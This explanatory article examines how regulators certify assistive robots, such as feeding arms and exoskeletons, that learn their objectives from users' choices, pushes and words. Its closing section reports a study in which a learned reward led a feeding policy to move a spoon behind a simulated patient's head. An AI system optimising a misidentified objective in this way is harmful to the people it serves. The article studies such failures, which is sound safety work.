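# Certifying assistive robots that learn their objectives from users

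## What are these robots, and which safety rules apply to them?

Assistive robots physically help people with a disability, illness or frailty to move or do everyday tasks. They include motorised arms that carry food to the mouth, powered frames that people wear on their legs, and wheeled machines that fetch things around the house. Rainbolt, Scalise and colleagues, who build and test feeding robots, say that millions of people cannot eat independently because of a disability, and that eating with a caregiver's help can make a person feel self-conscious, pressured or like a burden.

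Manufacturers must make sure that assistive robots are safe before selling them, and for the riskier ones an outside body checks the evidence. Engineers have built research robots that infer their objectives from a user's corrections, choices and ratings, and keep revising them during use. After a few months, such a robot may pursue a slightly different objective from the one it pursued in the test laboratory, even though every part is working properly. Whether existing rules are adequate for this depends first on which rules apply, and that depends more on the purpose the manufacturer declares than on the machine itself.

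### Three products, and what they learn today

The Florida company DESĪN sells Obi, a table-top arm with a spoon and a plate of four bowls. The user presses one switch to pick a bowl and another to call for a spoonful. According to DESĪN's *Instructions for Use* (2016), a caregiver sets where the spoon stops by taking hold of the arm, moving the spoon to a point in front of the user's mouth and pressing a button. Obi keeps that position, even when switched off, until someone teaches it another. Obi therefore learns from the people around it, but only a single point in space that a caregiver chose deliberately. It does not learn whether the diner would like a slower approach.

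The third-generation model, Obi3, has a "reward mode", which Fairman's *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* describes as a feature to enhance motivation and engagement. It is unrelated to a reward function, which is a robot's objective written as a formula. The formula scores possible behaviours, and the robot prefers those with higher scores.

HAL, from the Japanese company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a motorised brace around the legs. Electrodes on the skin pick up the faint electrical signals that accompany an attempt to move, and the motors add force to the movement. That would explain why *K171909*, Innolitics' copy of the US record of HAL's clearance in December 2017, lists a lack of residual motor function among the contraindications. HAL reacts to its wearer from moment to moment without changing its objective, while a therapist decides how much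 help it gives.

Stretch, made by the US company Hello Robot, is a robot for the home with a wheeled base, a vertical mast and a telescoping arm that ends in a gripper. People with severe paralysis have steered it around their own homes from a computer screen. Hello Robot has sold it mainly to researchers and developers, who write software for it, so what a Stretch learns from its user depends on that software. It may well learn nothing when a person steers it by remote control.

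### An invented feeding arm

None of these products, as their makers supply them, infers what its user wants. To explore what would happen if one did, we use an invented example, a feeding arm that bolts to a powered wheelchair, holds a fork, tracks the user's face with a camera and measures contact force at its wrist.

The robot's hardware is ordinary. The Canadian company Kinova already sells Jaco, a robotic arm for people who have lost most or all use of their own arms. FDA's *Assistive Arm Correction* describes Jaco as mounted on a motorised wheelchair and controlled through the chair's drive control. Jaco is also adapted to its user, but by an installer, who enters speed limits and no-go zones around the user's body during a set-up that may take several hours (Kinova, 2021).

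The invented arm would also have an installer's settings, but it adds a reward function that keeps changing. This formula gives weight to factors such as how fast the fork approaches, how close to the lips it stops, and how long the arm waits before offering the next bite. The arm adjusts those weights from user feedback, which may come from a caregiver pushing the fork back a little, or from the user picking the better of two approaches or rating the meal at the end. A separate piece of software, the policy, uses what the arm senses to choose its actions, and the arm recomputes the policy when the weights change. The learning does not change the factory-set force limit and emergency stop. These are safety functions, meaning that their failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

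### The vocabulary of certification

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an authority sets so that systems are designed and operated safely. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. Standards are documents, usually written by expert panels, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. By this definition, much of product safety law involves no certification, because only the manufacturer checks low-risk products.

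Safety assessment starts from hazards, which are anything that could cause harm, and risks, which combine how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A fork near a face is always a hazard, but the risk depends on the fork's speed, its force and how steadily the person can hold their head. DESĪN warns caregivers not to teach Obi a position where the spoon enters the mouth, or one that suits a reclining user, because either could lead to choking. The company has reduced other risks by design. The moving arm stops and backs off slightly if it meets an obstacle, and the spoon is likely to detach if it hits something.

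How much risk is acceptable, and to whom, depends on the intended use, which is the purpose the manufacturer declares for the product (EU law says "intended purpose"). DESĪN declares Obi for people aged five and over whose arms are impaired but who can chew and swallow without help. Obi would be much more dangerous for someone with a serious swallowing disorder, and DESĪN excludes such people unless an experienced physician or therapist judges it safe for them.

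In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. If a device needs review before sale, its manufacturer applies by one of three routes. In a 510(k), the manufacturer argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no such equivalent. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

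The European Union has no single agency in this position. Before a product goes on sale there, its manufacturer shows that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The manufacturer does this alone for low-risk products, but for riskier ones it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the work. The notified body may examine a specimen, the technical file or the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking. The legal requirements are broad, and European standards organisations supply most of the technical detail in harmonised standards, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary of the new machinery law by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet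 the requirements that standard covers.

### Declared purpose selects the regime

FDA staff have used Lego Mindstorm, a robotics construction kit, to illustrate why purpose matters. As a toy or teaching tool, the kit is optional and low in risk. If somebody uses the same motors and bricks to drive a rehabilitation device, the people near it are a population at risk, and a mistake affects their health.

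US law counts a product as a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body. The EU definition explicitly includes compensating for an injury or disability, which matters for feeding arms because they don't cure anything. DESiN's brochure *Independent Eating* (2018) says that its feeding arm, Obi, does not diagnose, treat or monitor a medical condition and only helps people compensate for an injury or disability. DESiN still sells Obi as a medical device. In the instructions for use, it adds that Obi has the potential to alleviate or prevent problems including aspiration pneumonia, malnutrition and dehydration. Manufacturers have some freedom in how they word these descriptions, and the wording matters legally.

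If the maker of the hypothetical arm advertised it to office workers who want to eat lunch while typing, the arm would have no medical purpose. In the EU, it would fall under machinery law, and general product safety law would cover risks that machinery law does not. In the United States, it would be a consumer product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not review ordinary products before they are sold, but it can act against dangerous ones already on sale.

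A home robot that fetches and carries for anyone who buys it is normally not a medical device. The international standard for such robots is ISO 13482. According to Fisher and colleagues, its 2014 edition deals in particular with mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. The final draft of the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in personal and commercial use but excludes medical applications. A leg exoskeleton can therefore be a physical assistant robot when a healthy but tired walker wears it, and a medical device when the wearer's legs are paralysed.

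### The US classes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices are subject only to general controls, such as registration, truthful labelling and complaint files. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are written requirements for one type of device. Class III devices require premarket approval. Several entries in FDA's *21 CFR Part 890*, which covers physical medicine devices, could apply to an assistive robot.

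| Type of device | Section | Class | Submission before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activity assist device, including eating aids | 890.5050 | I | None, within the limits of 890.9 |
| Wheelchair accessory | 890.3910 | I | None, within the limits of 890.9, unless it is a protective restraint |
| External limb prosthetic component, including powered hands | 890.3420 | I | None, within the limits of 890.9 |
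| Powered wheelchair | 890.3860 | II | 510(k) |
| Arm prosthesis with simultaneously powered elbow or shoulder | 890.3450 | II | 510(k) |
| Powered lower extremity exoskeleton | 890.3480 | II | 510(k) |
| Rigid pneumatic structure orthosis | 890.3610 | III | Premarket approval |

Exoskeletons are easy to classify. FDA's *Product Classification* database lists them as prescription class II devices that need a 510(k). According to the Federal Register (2015), in June 2014 the FDA granted a manufacturer's request to place a new device in class II, and every later firm with a powered exoskeleton must meet the same special controls. These fairly demanding controls require the manufacturer to verify and validate the software and analyse its hazards, test the commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, run clinical testing, and supply a training programme for clinician, user and companion.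 RegDataLab's *PHL — Powered Exoskeleton Class II* lists clearances for Medical HAL in May 2024, Lifeward's ReWalk 7 in March 2025 and Wandercraft's Atalante X in October 2025.

Feeding arms are harder to classify. Section 890.5050 covers "a modified adaptor or utensil" that helps a patient perform a specific function, and it lists eating aids among its examples. These devices are in class I and need no submission. If the maker does not present them as sterile, they are also exempt from the FDA's manufacturing quality rules, except those on records and complaint files. The drafters evidently had bent spoons and padded handles in mind, and FDA's *Product Classification* lists a grooming adaptor under the same section. But Fairman reports that powered feeding devices belong there too, and DESĪN's statement of intended use begins by calling Obi "a reusable robotic utensil", using the same word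 as the regulation.

Fairman works for DESĪN, so that reading of the rule is the manufacturer's, and an exempt device reaches the market without an FDA reviewer having considered the question. The company does have some evidence. In Fairman's study, people with severe impairment of both arms used Obi3 at home for a week, with no adverse events. Among the 15 who completed the surveys, the mean score for self-feeding impairment fell from 3.80 to 0.60, though the scale was DESĪN's own and nobody has validated it. A week at home is reasonable evidence about an arm whose behavior stays the same, but it would be much weaker evidence about one that learns.

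FDA's section 890.9 exempts a device only to the extent that it has "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of devices already sold within its type. A manufacturer must file a submission if the device has a different intended use or "operates using a different fundamental scientific technology". The regulation's example is a surgical instrument that cuts tissue with a laser beam instead of a metal blade.

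The text does not settle whether a learned reward function would take the invented arm over that line. The arm's maker could argue that it does what Obi does, carrying food to a mouth, and that software which tunes the speed and stopping distance is very different from replacing a blade with a laser. The opposing argument is that switches and stored settings control every feeding device in the type so far, and an objective that changes with use is not obviously a characteristic anyone foresaw for a modified utensil. The second argument seems to fit the wording better, particularly the condition about foreseeable characteristics. The manufacturer would be the first to decide, and it has an interest in the answer.

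The maker might also choose a different entry in the table. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Jaco* (2024) lists Kinova's arm as a powered hand, an "external limb component", which matches the wording of a class I type. The powered arm prosthesis in section 890.3450 is also a motorised arm with several joints, but it replaces a missing limb on the user's body and is in class II, with special controls that include clinical testing. (The "Class 1" in the title of the Jaco record refers to the most serious kind of recall, whereas class I is the lowest-risk group of devices.) A device in a low class can still be dangerous. The FDA warned that the fault behind the Jaco recall, a fire hazard, could cause burns or death, though it had no reports of injuries.

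A device's declared purpose determines which body of law applies and narrows down its type, but its class also depends on its technology and history. The pneumatic orthosis at the bottom of the table, a pressurised suit that helps paraplegic people walk, has a purpose close to that of an exoskeleton but is one class higher.

### The European counterpart

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and assigns devices to them by general rules, whereas the FDA keeps a catalogue of device types. A powered device is in class I unless a stricter rule applies. DESĪN places Obi in class I and describes it as "active" (it has a power source), non-sterile and non-measuring. A class I device needs a notified body for sterility or a measuring function if it has either, so Obi does not need one. A therapeutic exoskeleton that supplies energy to the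 body would normally be in class IIa or IIb, which require a notified body.

A feeding arm is also a machine. Under Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation, a medical device that is also machinery must meet the health and safety requirements of machinery law as well, if a hazard relevant under that law exists and to the extent that those requirements are more specific than the medical ones. Moving joints are the obvious example. DESĪN warns that Obi's arm can pinch young children's fingers, a type of hazard that machinery law has long covered. The manufacturer still follows the medical procedure and addresses the extra requirements within it. The article refers to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the new Machinery Regulation replaces from 20 January 2027.

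If the hypothetical arm were sold for people who cannot feed themselves, it would probably enter the EU market as a class I medical device that must also meet some machinery requirements, with the manufacturer itself declaring that the arm complies. It would be regulated as machinery if it were sold to the office workers instead. EU-OSHA notes that the new machinery regulation requires third-party assessment only for high-risk products.

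Cyberdyne has had HAL certified both as a medical device and for non-medical use. In Japan, the company has offered a welfare version as a walking aid outside medical treatment, which the Japan Quality Assurance Organization certified against the draft of ISO 13482 in February 2013. That August, TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the medical model under the European device rules then in force. The underlying technology was much the same, but the assessments differed in scope. ISO 13482 is about whether a robot will hurt the people who touch it, while a medical assessment also has to consider whether the device benefits its patients.

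### The product on the test bench and the product at the table

Despite their differences, these regimes implicitly assume that people use the same product that somebody assessed. The FDA's special controls for exoskeletons require instructions for users on "all available modes or states of the device", which a manufacturer can provide only if it knows those states at the time of sale. Under one of the EU's procedures for machinery, a notified body examines a single specimen, and the manufacturer then ensures that every later unit conforms to that type. DESĪN tells its customers not to modify Obi in any way.

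Products change after sale as joints wear and spoons warp, so manufacturers set maintenance schedules; DESĪN suggests new plates and spoons every year. Manufacturers also issue new software, which the law treats as their decision, and they have to consider whether it calls for a fresh assessment. A change in the invented arm's objective involves neither wear nor a decision by the manufacturer. After three months in different homes, two of these arms with the same model number and software version could behave differently, while the test file would still describe the arm as it left the factory. One might stop six centimetres from the user's lips and wait, while the other comes within two and offers the next bite as soon as the fork is empty.

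## How does a robot learn its objective from its user?

Two feeding arms with the same software can come to behave differently because the software includes a rule for changing some of its own numbers. The rule is short enough to work through by hand. Researchers use versions of it whether people teach the robot by choosing between movements, pushing the arm or showing it what to do.

### The policy, the weights and the features

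A robot arm can carry a fork to someone's mouth along many paths. To compare them, the software measures each path on a few features, which are properties a user might care about. In *Assistax* (2025), a simulated benchmark for assistive robots, the features are how hard the robot presses, how fast its hand moves and how often it makes a new contact (a penalty on new contacts discourages poking). Our invented feeding arm has two features, speed and clearance from the face, each scored from 0 to 1.

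The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_{\text{speed}}\,\Phi_{\text{speed}}(\xi) + w_{\text{clearance}}\,\Phi_{\text{clearance}}(\xi)$$

Here ξ is a path, Φ(ξ) is its list of feature scores and w is the list of weights. Suppose a slow approach scores 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for clearance, while a fast one scores 0.8 and 0.3. The arm's factory weights are 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for clearance. The slow approach has a weighted total of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the fast one has a total of 0.50.

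To act on these scores, the arm needs a policy. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest design, in which a planner takes the weights and returns the path with the highest reward. The arm therefore approaches slowly.

The policy can change while the objective stays the same. An engineer might install a better planner that finds a third path, scoring 0.5 for speed and 0.7 for clearance. That path earns 0.62 overall, so the arm would take it instead.

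The features can change too. If an update measured clearance from the tip of the nose instead of the lips, a slow approach from above might score only 0.65 for clearance. Its reward would drop to 0.47, below the fast approach's 0.50. Anyone who inspected only the weights would miss this change, because the weights would be the same as before.

In most of the research on personalisation, though, the engineers fix the features in advance and user feedback changes the weights.

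### What one answer does

People do not always pick the option that scores higher. They get distracted, or the two options look alike, or they care about something the robot does not measure. The usual model therefore gives only a probability that a person will prefer path B to path A:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(B) - R(A)]}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If B's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Many versions multiply the difference by a "rationality" parameter, which ranges from near zero for a person who picks almost at random to high values for one who nearly always picks the higher-scoring option.

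Once the user has picked B, the software nudges the weights in the direction that makes this choice more probable under the model:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[1 - P(B \succ A)]\,[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)]$$

The last bracket sets the direction of the update. If B was faster than A, the weight on speed goes up. The middle bracket measures how surprising the answer was, so an answer to which the model gave a high probability barely changes the weights. The engineers choose the step size η, which scales the entire update.

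Suppose the user of the invented arm sees both approaches at lunch and picks the fast one. At the factory weights, the model gave that choice a probability of 48.5%, so the middle bracket is 0.515. The fast approach differs from the slow one by +0.6 in speed and −0.5 in clearance. With a step size of 0.2, the weight on speed rises by about 0.062 to 0.4618, and the weight on clearance falls by about 0.051 to 0.5485. The fast approach now scores 0.534 and the slow one 0.531.

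The fast approach now scores about 0.003 higher, and the arm will use it at every meal until further feedback changes the weights. One answer has changed the robot's objective without a software release. The model's estimate of the probability that the user would choose "fast" rose only from 48.5% to just over 50%, but the planner always takes the top-scoring path, even when the margin is tiny, so the behaviour switches completely.

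With a step size of 0.1 instead, the slow approach would still be ahead by 0.029 after the first answer, so the arm would keep using it. A second identical answer would make the arm switch approaches. A tester who watched the arm between the two answers would see no change in its behaviour, even though its objective had already moved about halfway to the point where it switches.

The formula also sets no lower limit on the weights. Unless the engineers added one, a user who picked "fast" fifteen times in a row at a step size of 0.2 would push the weight on clearance below zero, and the arm would then treat closeness to the face as an advantage.

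Wilde and colleagues show that even a perfectly consistent user reveals very little with each choice. If the user picks "fast" here, the robot learns only that the weight on speed is at least five sixths of the weight on clearance, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that. They propose letting users move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path, which narrows the possibilities faster.

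Another common remedy is to keep a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single estimate. After each answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weights that would have predicted it. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the software asked ten questions per task, updating the distribution after every answer and using it to pick the next question. This is more cautious than keeping a single estimate, but the arm still generally moves according to the average or most probable weights. *CRED* (2026) inferred reward functions from the choices of 25 people and then ran them on physical robots.

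### Fourteen people and three ways of asking

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods for choosing which movements the robot offers the user to rank. The first, information gain, offers the movements whose ranking would give the most information about the weights. These are easy to tell apart, but they do not improve during the session, so users see little sign that the robot is learning. The second, a search method called CMA-ES, concentrates on movements like those the user has already ranked highly. Its suggestions improve but tend to look alike. The third, the team's own CMA-ES-IG, also concentrates on movements like those ranked highly, but picks ones that differ clearly from each other.

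The team recruited 14 people aged 19 to 32, and each used all three methods in random order. They taught Kinova's Jaco arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to make happy, sad and angry gestures. In each round, a participant watched three movements and dragged them into order of preference. Participants rated each method after using it for five minutes.

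| Mean rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = .016), but not significantly easier than information gain. It scored significantly better than both on perceived adaptation (p = .033 and p = .009) and overall rank (p = .022 and p = .009).

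These are decent results for a teaching method, but they measure how the teaching felt, and a satisfied user is weak evidence that the robot has the right objective. The study could not check whether the arm had learned the right weights, because nobody knows the participants' true weights. The team could check this in simulations, where the researchers set the true weights. With eight features, information gain, the method people liked least, recovered the weights slightly better than CMA-ES-IG (0.848 against 0.828, where 1 is a perfect match). With 32 features, information gain did much worse than CMA-ES-IG (0.374 against 0.517).

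Unusually, the features in this study were defined by a neural network instead of a person. The team trained the network on 1,000 handover movements to summarise each one in four numbers, and the weights were applied to those numbers. None of the four has a name like "speed" or "clearance", so a person inspecting the weights could not tell what the arm had been taught to favour.

The participants were also not the people who would most need such a robot. In *Improving through Interaction*, the longer journal version, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they used a convenience sample of university students, and they call for studies with people who have motor impairments. Such users may answer through an eye tracker or a sip-and-puff switch, and these devices would introduce their own errors.

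### Learning from a push

Robots that work near people normally treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that this wastes information. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that its objective is wrong.

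Their method runs while the arm is still moving. First, the software takes the force of the push and bends the planned path in that direction, moving neighbouring points smoothly along with the one the person touched. It treats the bent path as the one the person intended. It then adds up the features along both paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_{\text{intended}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})]$$

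Finally, it replans the rest of the movement with the new weights. The formula closely resembles the one for choices, with α now as the step size. But it has no term for surprise, so a push that the robot might have expected counts as much as one it could not have expected.

Suppose that at dinner a caregiver thinks the invented arm comes too close and pushes the fork back. The planned approach scored 0.8 for speed and 0.3 for clearance, and the bent path scores 0.7 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, the weight on speed falls by 0.02 and the weight on clearance rises by 0.04. The slow approach is ahead again, by 0.559 to 0.530. The formula doesn't account for who pushed the arm, so the caregiver has overturned the choice the user made at lunch, possibly without knowing about it. With a feeding arm, someone other than the user will normally make the corrections, because most people who cannot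 lift a fork cannot push a robot either.

The caregiver may have wanted only more clearance, but the push also lowered the weight on speed. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To avoid it, they assume that each correction is about one feature. The software works out which feature the person most likely meant to change and adjusts only that feature's weight. In the example, that would be clearance, and the slow approach would win by a smaller margin, 0.563 to 0.546. The assumption seems reasonable for a brief nudge, but less so when somebody grabs the arm and pulls it away.

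According to Losey and colleagues, the robot changes its reward function instead of just storing the corrected path because a reward carries over to new situations. If a person pushes the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next table. This makes the method useful, but it also means that a push during one task can change how the robot does others. A caregiver who pushes the invented arm away during soup also changes how it will deliver toast, whereas teaching Obi a new spoon position changes only that position.

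Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method on a Jaco arm with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm started with the wrong objective for carrying a cup, and the participants had to push it to keep the cup upright, keep the cup low over the table or steer it around a laptop. In one condition the arm learned from the pushes, and in the other it gave way and then returned to its path. Each movement lasted 15 seconds. When the arm learned, people used less force and spent less time pushing in all three tasks. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they rated the arm 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it did not.

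However, participants did not find the learning arm any easier to predict than the ordinary one. They rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.7, against 4.9 for the ordinary arm, which is no real difference. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning arm would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". Such a change is less tolerable when the arm is holding a fork near someone's eyes than when it is moving a cup on a table.

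The researchers also made the problem easier than it would be in a home. They chose the correct objective themselves, showed it to the participants and gave the software the two relevant features. The study is good evidence that people can move a robot's weights towards a known target within seconds. It is much weaker evidence that a robot can find out what somebody wants when only that person knows.

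Newer methods get more information from each correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat a correction as a set of choices in which the person prefers the corrected path to the planned one. They also use the moments before the correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, or had peaked and then declined, until the person stepped in. They tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people. The comparisons with the corrected path were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and the moments before the correction were good for predicting corrections. The learned function is not a weighted sum, so there is no short list of weights to inspect.

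### Learning from demonstrations and from words

In a demonstration, the person performs the whole movement, often by guiding the arm by hand. The software looks for weights that would make this movement a good one:

$$p(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$$

Learning from demonstrations uses the same choice model, except that the person chooses from every path the arm could have taken instead of from two. In the standard method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the software adjusts the weights until the paths it predicts have the same average features as the demonstrated ones. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used this method to learn rewards from people's demonstrations on a real tabletop arm. The robot usually learns from demonstrations after they are over, whereas a push can change the movement under way.

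Demonstrations show in detail how a person moves but give little indication of why. A caregiver who guides the fork in a wide, slow arc may be avoiding the user's glasses, or may just be nervous about the machine. Both explanations fit the movement, but they lead to different weights in the learned objective.

A user can settle some of this in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that changes the features themselves. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics and drop a feature that no longer matters. A separate step then learns the weights from demonstrations. If a user told the invented arm "mind my glasses", FLEX might add distance from the glasses as a feature and then broaden it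 to cover hearing aids and breathing tubes.

In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A rival method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people also typed corrections for a robot arm, which they watched in simulation because some of the rival methods made it move erratically.

FLEX does more than change weights. A language model writes the code that computes each new feature, so an ordinary remark from a user can put new code into the robot. FLEX also ignores part of what people say. From "stay even further away", for example, it identifies which feature matters but not how much more it should matter.

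Other systems turn words directly into a policy without learning a reward function. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of Hello Robot's Stretch preparing a meal and commented on its speed, its distance and how often it announced what it was doing. Language models converted the comments into decision trees, with rules such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the user's side. A therapist can read such rules, which is an advantage over a list of weights.

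*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding robot that is probably the closest match to the invented arm. Users state their preferences in speech or text, and a language model edits the tree of behaviours that the robot follows. FEAST was tested in homes for five days with two community researchers. It adapts to the person it feeds by changing its policy rather than its objective.

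The study by Shankar and colleagues also measured how much teaching people can manage. A full set of paired comparisons would have required 153 answers, but participants gave only about 41 within the 30-minute limit and found the task exhausting. Giving free comments took them a little over six minutes. Choosing the questions better would reduce the number of answers needed, but a feeding arm will probably still have few to learn from. Its designers could compensate with a larger step size, but a single mistaken answer would then change the objective more.

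### One arm, or every arm

So far, each piece of feedback has changed only one robot. A manufacturer could instead collect feedback from many homes, use it to retrain a model that all its robots share, and send them the new version.

Robotics research has been moving towards large shared models. According to *RoboReward* (2026), earlier learned reward models typically served a single robot set-up. *Robometer* (2026) presents one trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts and videos of people. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a general robot model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own experience, alongside a second model that estimates how well a task is going. These models mainly concern whether a robot is succeeding at a task, not whether a particular person likes the fork to stop six centimetres away, so a product might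 well combine them with learning from its user.

Learning from one user and learning from a fleet carry different risks. When one arm learns from one user, its objective can change in the middle of a meal because of a single answer. No engineer reviews the change first, and it has no version number, but a mistake affects only one home. With fleet learning, the manufacturer decides when to retrain, and it can test the new model, number it and hold it back if something looks wrong. But a fault that it misses reaches every home that installs the update. Pooling users' data can also override unusual needs. Suppose ninety of a hundred users like a fast approach, and the other ten need a slow one because they cannot hold their heads steady. A single set of weights fitted to all hundred would probably favour the fast approach for everyone.

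A sensible design might share the features across the fleet and let each arm learn its own weights, but a new version of the features changes what the old weights mean. An arm whose user had settled on weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would switch from slow to fast if the update measured clearance from the nose instead of the lips, as in the earlier example. The manufacturer could test the update thoroughly at the factory weights and still not know how it would affect arms that had learned thousands of different weights in people's homes.

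## How can a learned objective cause harm when nothing has broken?

The hypothetical feeding arm may press a fork into someone's lip because its wrist sensor reads too low, and an engineer who tests the sensor will find the cause. But if the arm approaches too fast because the weights in its learned objective have shifted, the engineer will find that the motors, the camera and the learning software all meet their specifications. The arm is competently pursuing an objective that is wrong for the person it is feeding.

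The harm can be physical, such as when the fork hits a tooth or food arrives while the user is still swallowing. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that keep improving after deployment, points out that a preference learned by a robot also affects how much force the robot applies. Probably more often, the arm would just feed the user badly. Food would land in the user's lap, or the user would tire and leave half the meal, which is serious for someone who has no other way to eat. A user who is unhurt and well fed can still lose control of the meal because the arm has learned a habit they cannot correct.

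Researchers have studied at least five ways a robot can end up with the wrong objective. Most of the main results date from before 2025, and newer work has refined them more than overturned them.

### The robot does not measure what the user cares about

Suppose a caregiver thinks the invented arm's fork passes too close to the user's eyes, and pushes it down. The arm scores paths only on speed and clearance from the lips, so it cannot represent the caregiver's concern. The lower path is just as slow but runs nearer the lips, so its clearance score drops from 0.8 to 0.55. With the factory weights and a step size of 0.2, the push lowers the weight on clearance from 0.6 to 0.55. After three such pushes, all meant to protect the user's eyes, the weight is 0.45 and the fast approach outscores the slow one, 0.455 to 0.440, so the arm comes in faster and closer.

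*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested how learning software handles this kind of feedback. The researchers asked 12 people to guide a Jaco arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop, while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The software had three features, including distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person. It also estimated the "rationality" parameter, which engineers usually fix in advance. A low estimate meant that no combination of weights explained the demonstration well.

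From one starting position, the estimate was correctly low for every combination. From another, some people's paths happened to stay clear of the laptop as well, and the software inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to protect it.

In a second experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it carried a cup. The software lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Ordinary learning changed the weights after every push, while the team's version learned less from pushes that its features explained badly. The team's version ended up significantly closer to the correct behaviour when the feature was missing (p = .001), and the two did about equally well when it was present. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the team's version (p = .0046), but they did not rate it any better at completing the task. That makes sense, because learning less from a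 push limits the damage without revealing what the person meant.

Adding features does not reliably solve the problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the more a robot can represent, the more likely some combination of weights will explain any given push, which makes misreadings harder to detect.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with a related case, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations give little information about it. People's paths may pass a laptop at many different distances because they don't care about the laptop or because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the data look the same either way. The software looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the user which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In simulation and on a real arm, this method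 recovered people's objectives significantly better than random questions did. But it can ask only about features on its list, so the caregiver who was worried about the user's eyes would never be asked about them.

Even when the software credits a correction to the right feature, it can still misjudge what the person wants. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that the new path may be merely acceptable to the person rather than ideal. A caregiver who pushes the fork back two centimetres may have wanted five.

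### The reward matches the user's choices for the wrong reason

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot arm that had to bring a spoonful of food to a simulated patient's mouth. They used the task's predefined true reward function to answer 52,326 comparisons between movements, which is far more help than a home robot would get. They trained a small neural network on those answers, and it correctly predicted 97.6% of the answers to 1,770 comparisons it had not seen.

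A policy trained to maximise the learned reward fed the patient successfully in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

Let *d* be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward rose as the distance |*d*| shrank, but the network had learned a reward that rose as *d* itself decreased. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, where both rewards rank positions the same way. Beyond the mouth, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further back, so −10 cm scores higher than zero. The policy therefore drew the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes behind it.

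The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed the patient properly. The true reward gave them −27 and 129 respectively. As the policy got better at maximising the learned reward, it moved further from the examples on which that reward had been accurate.

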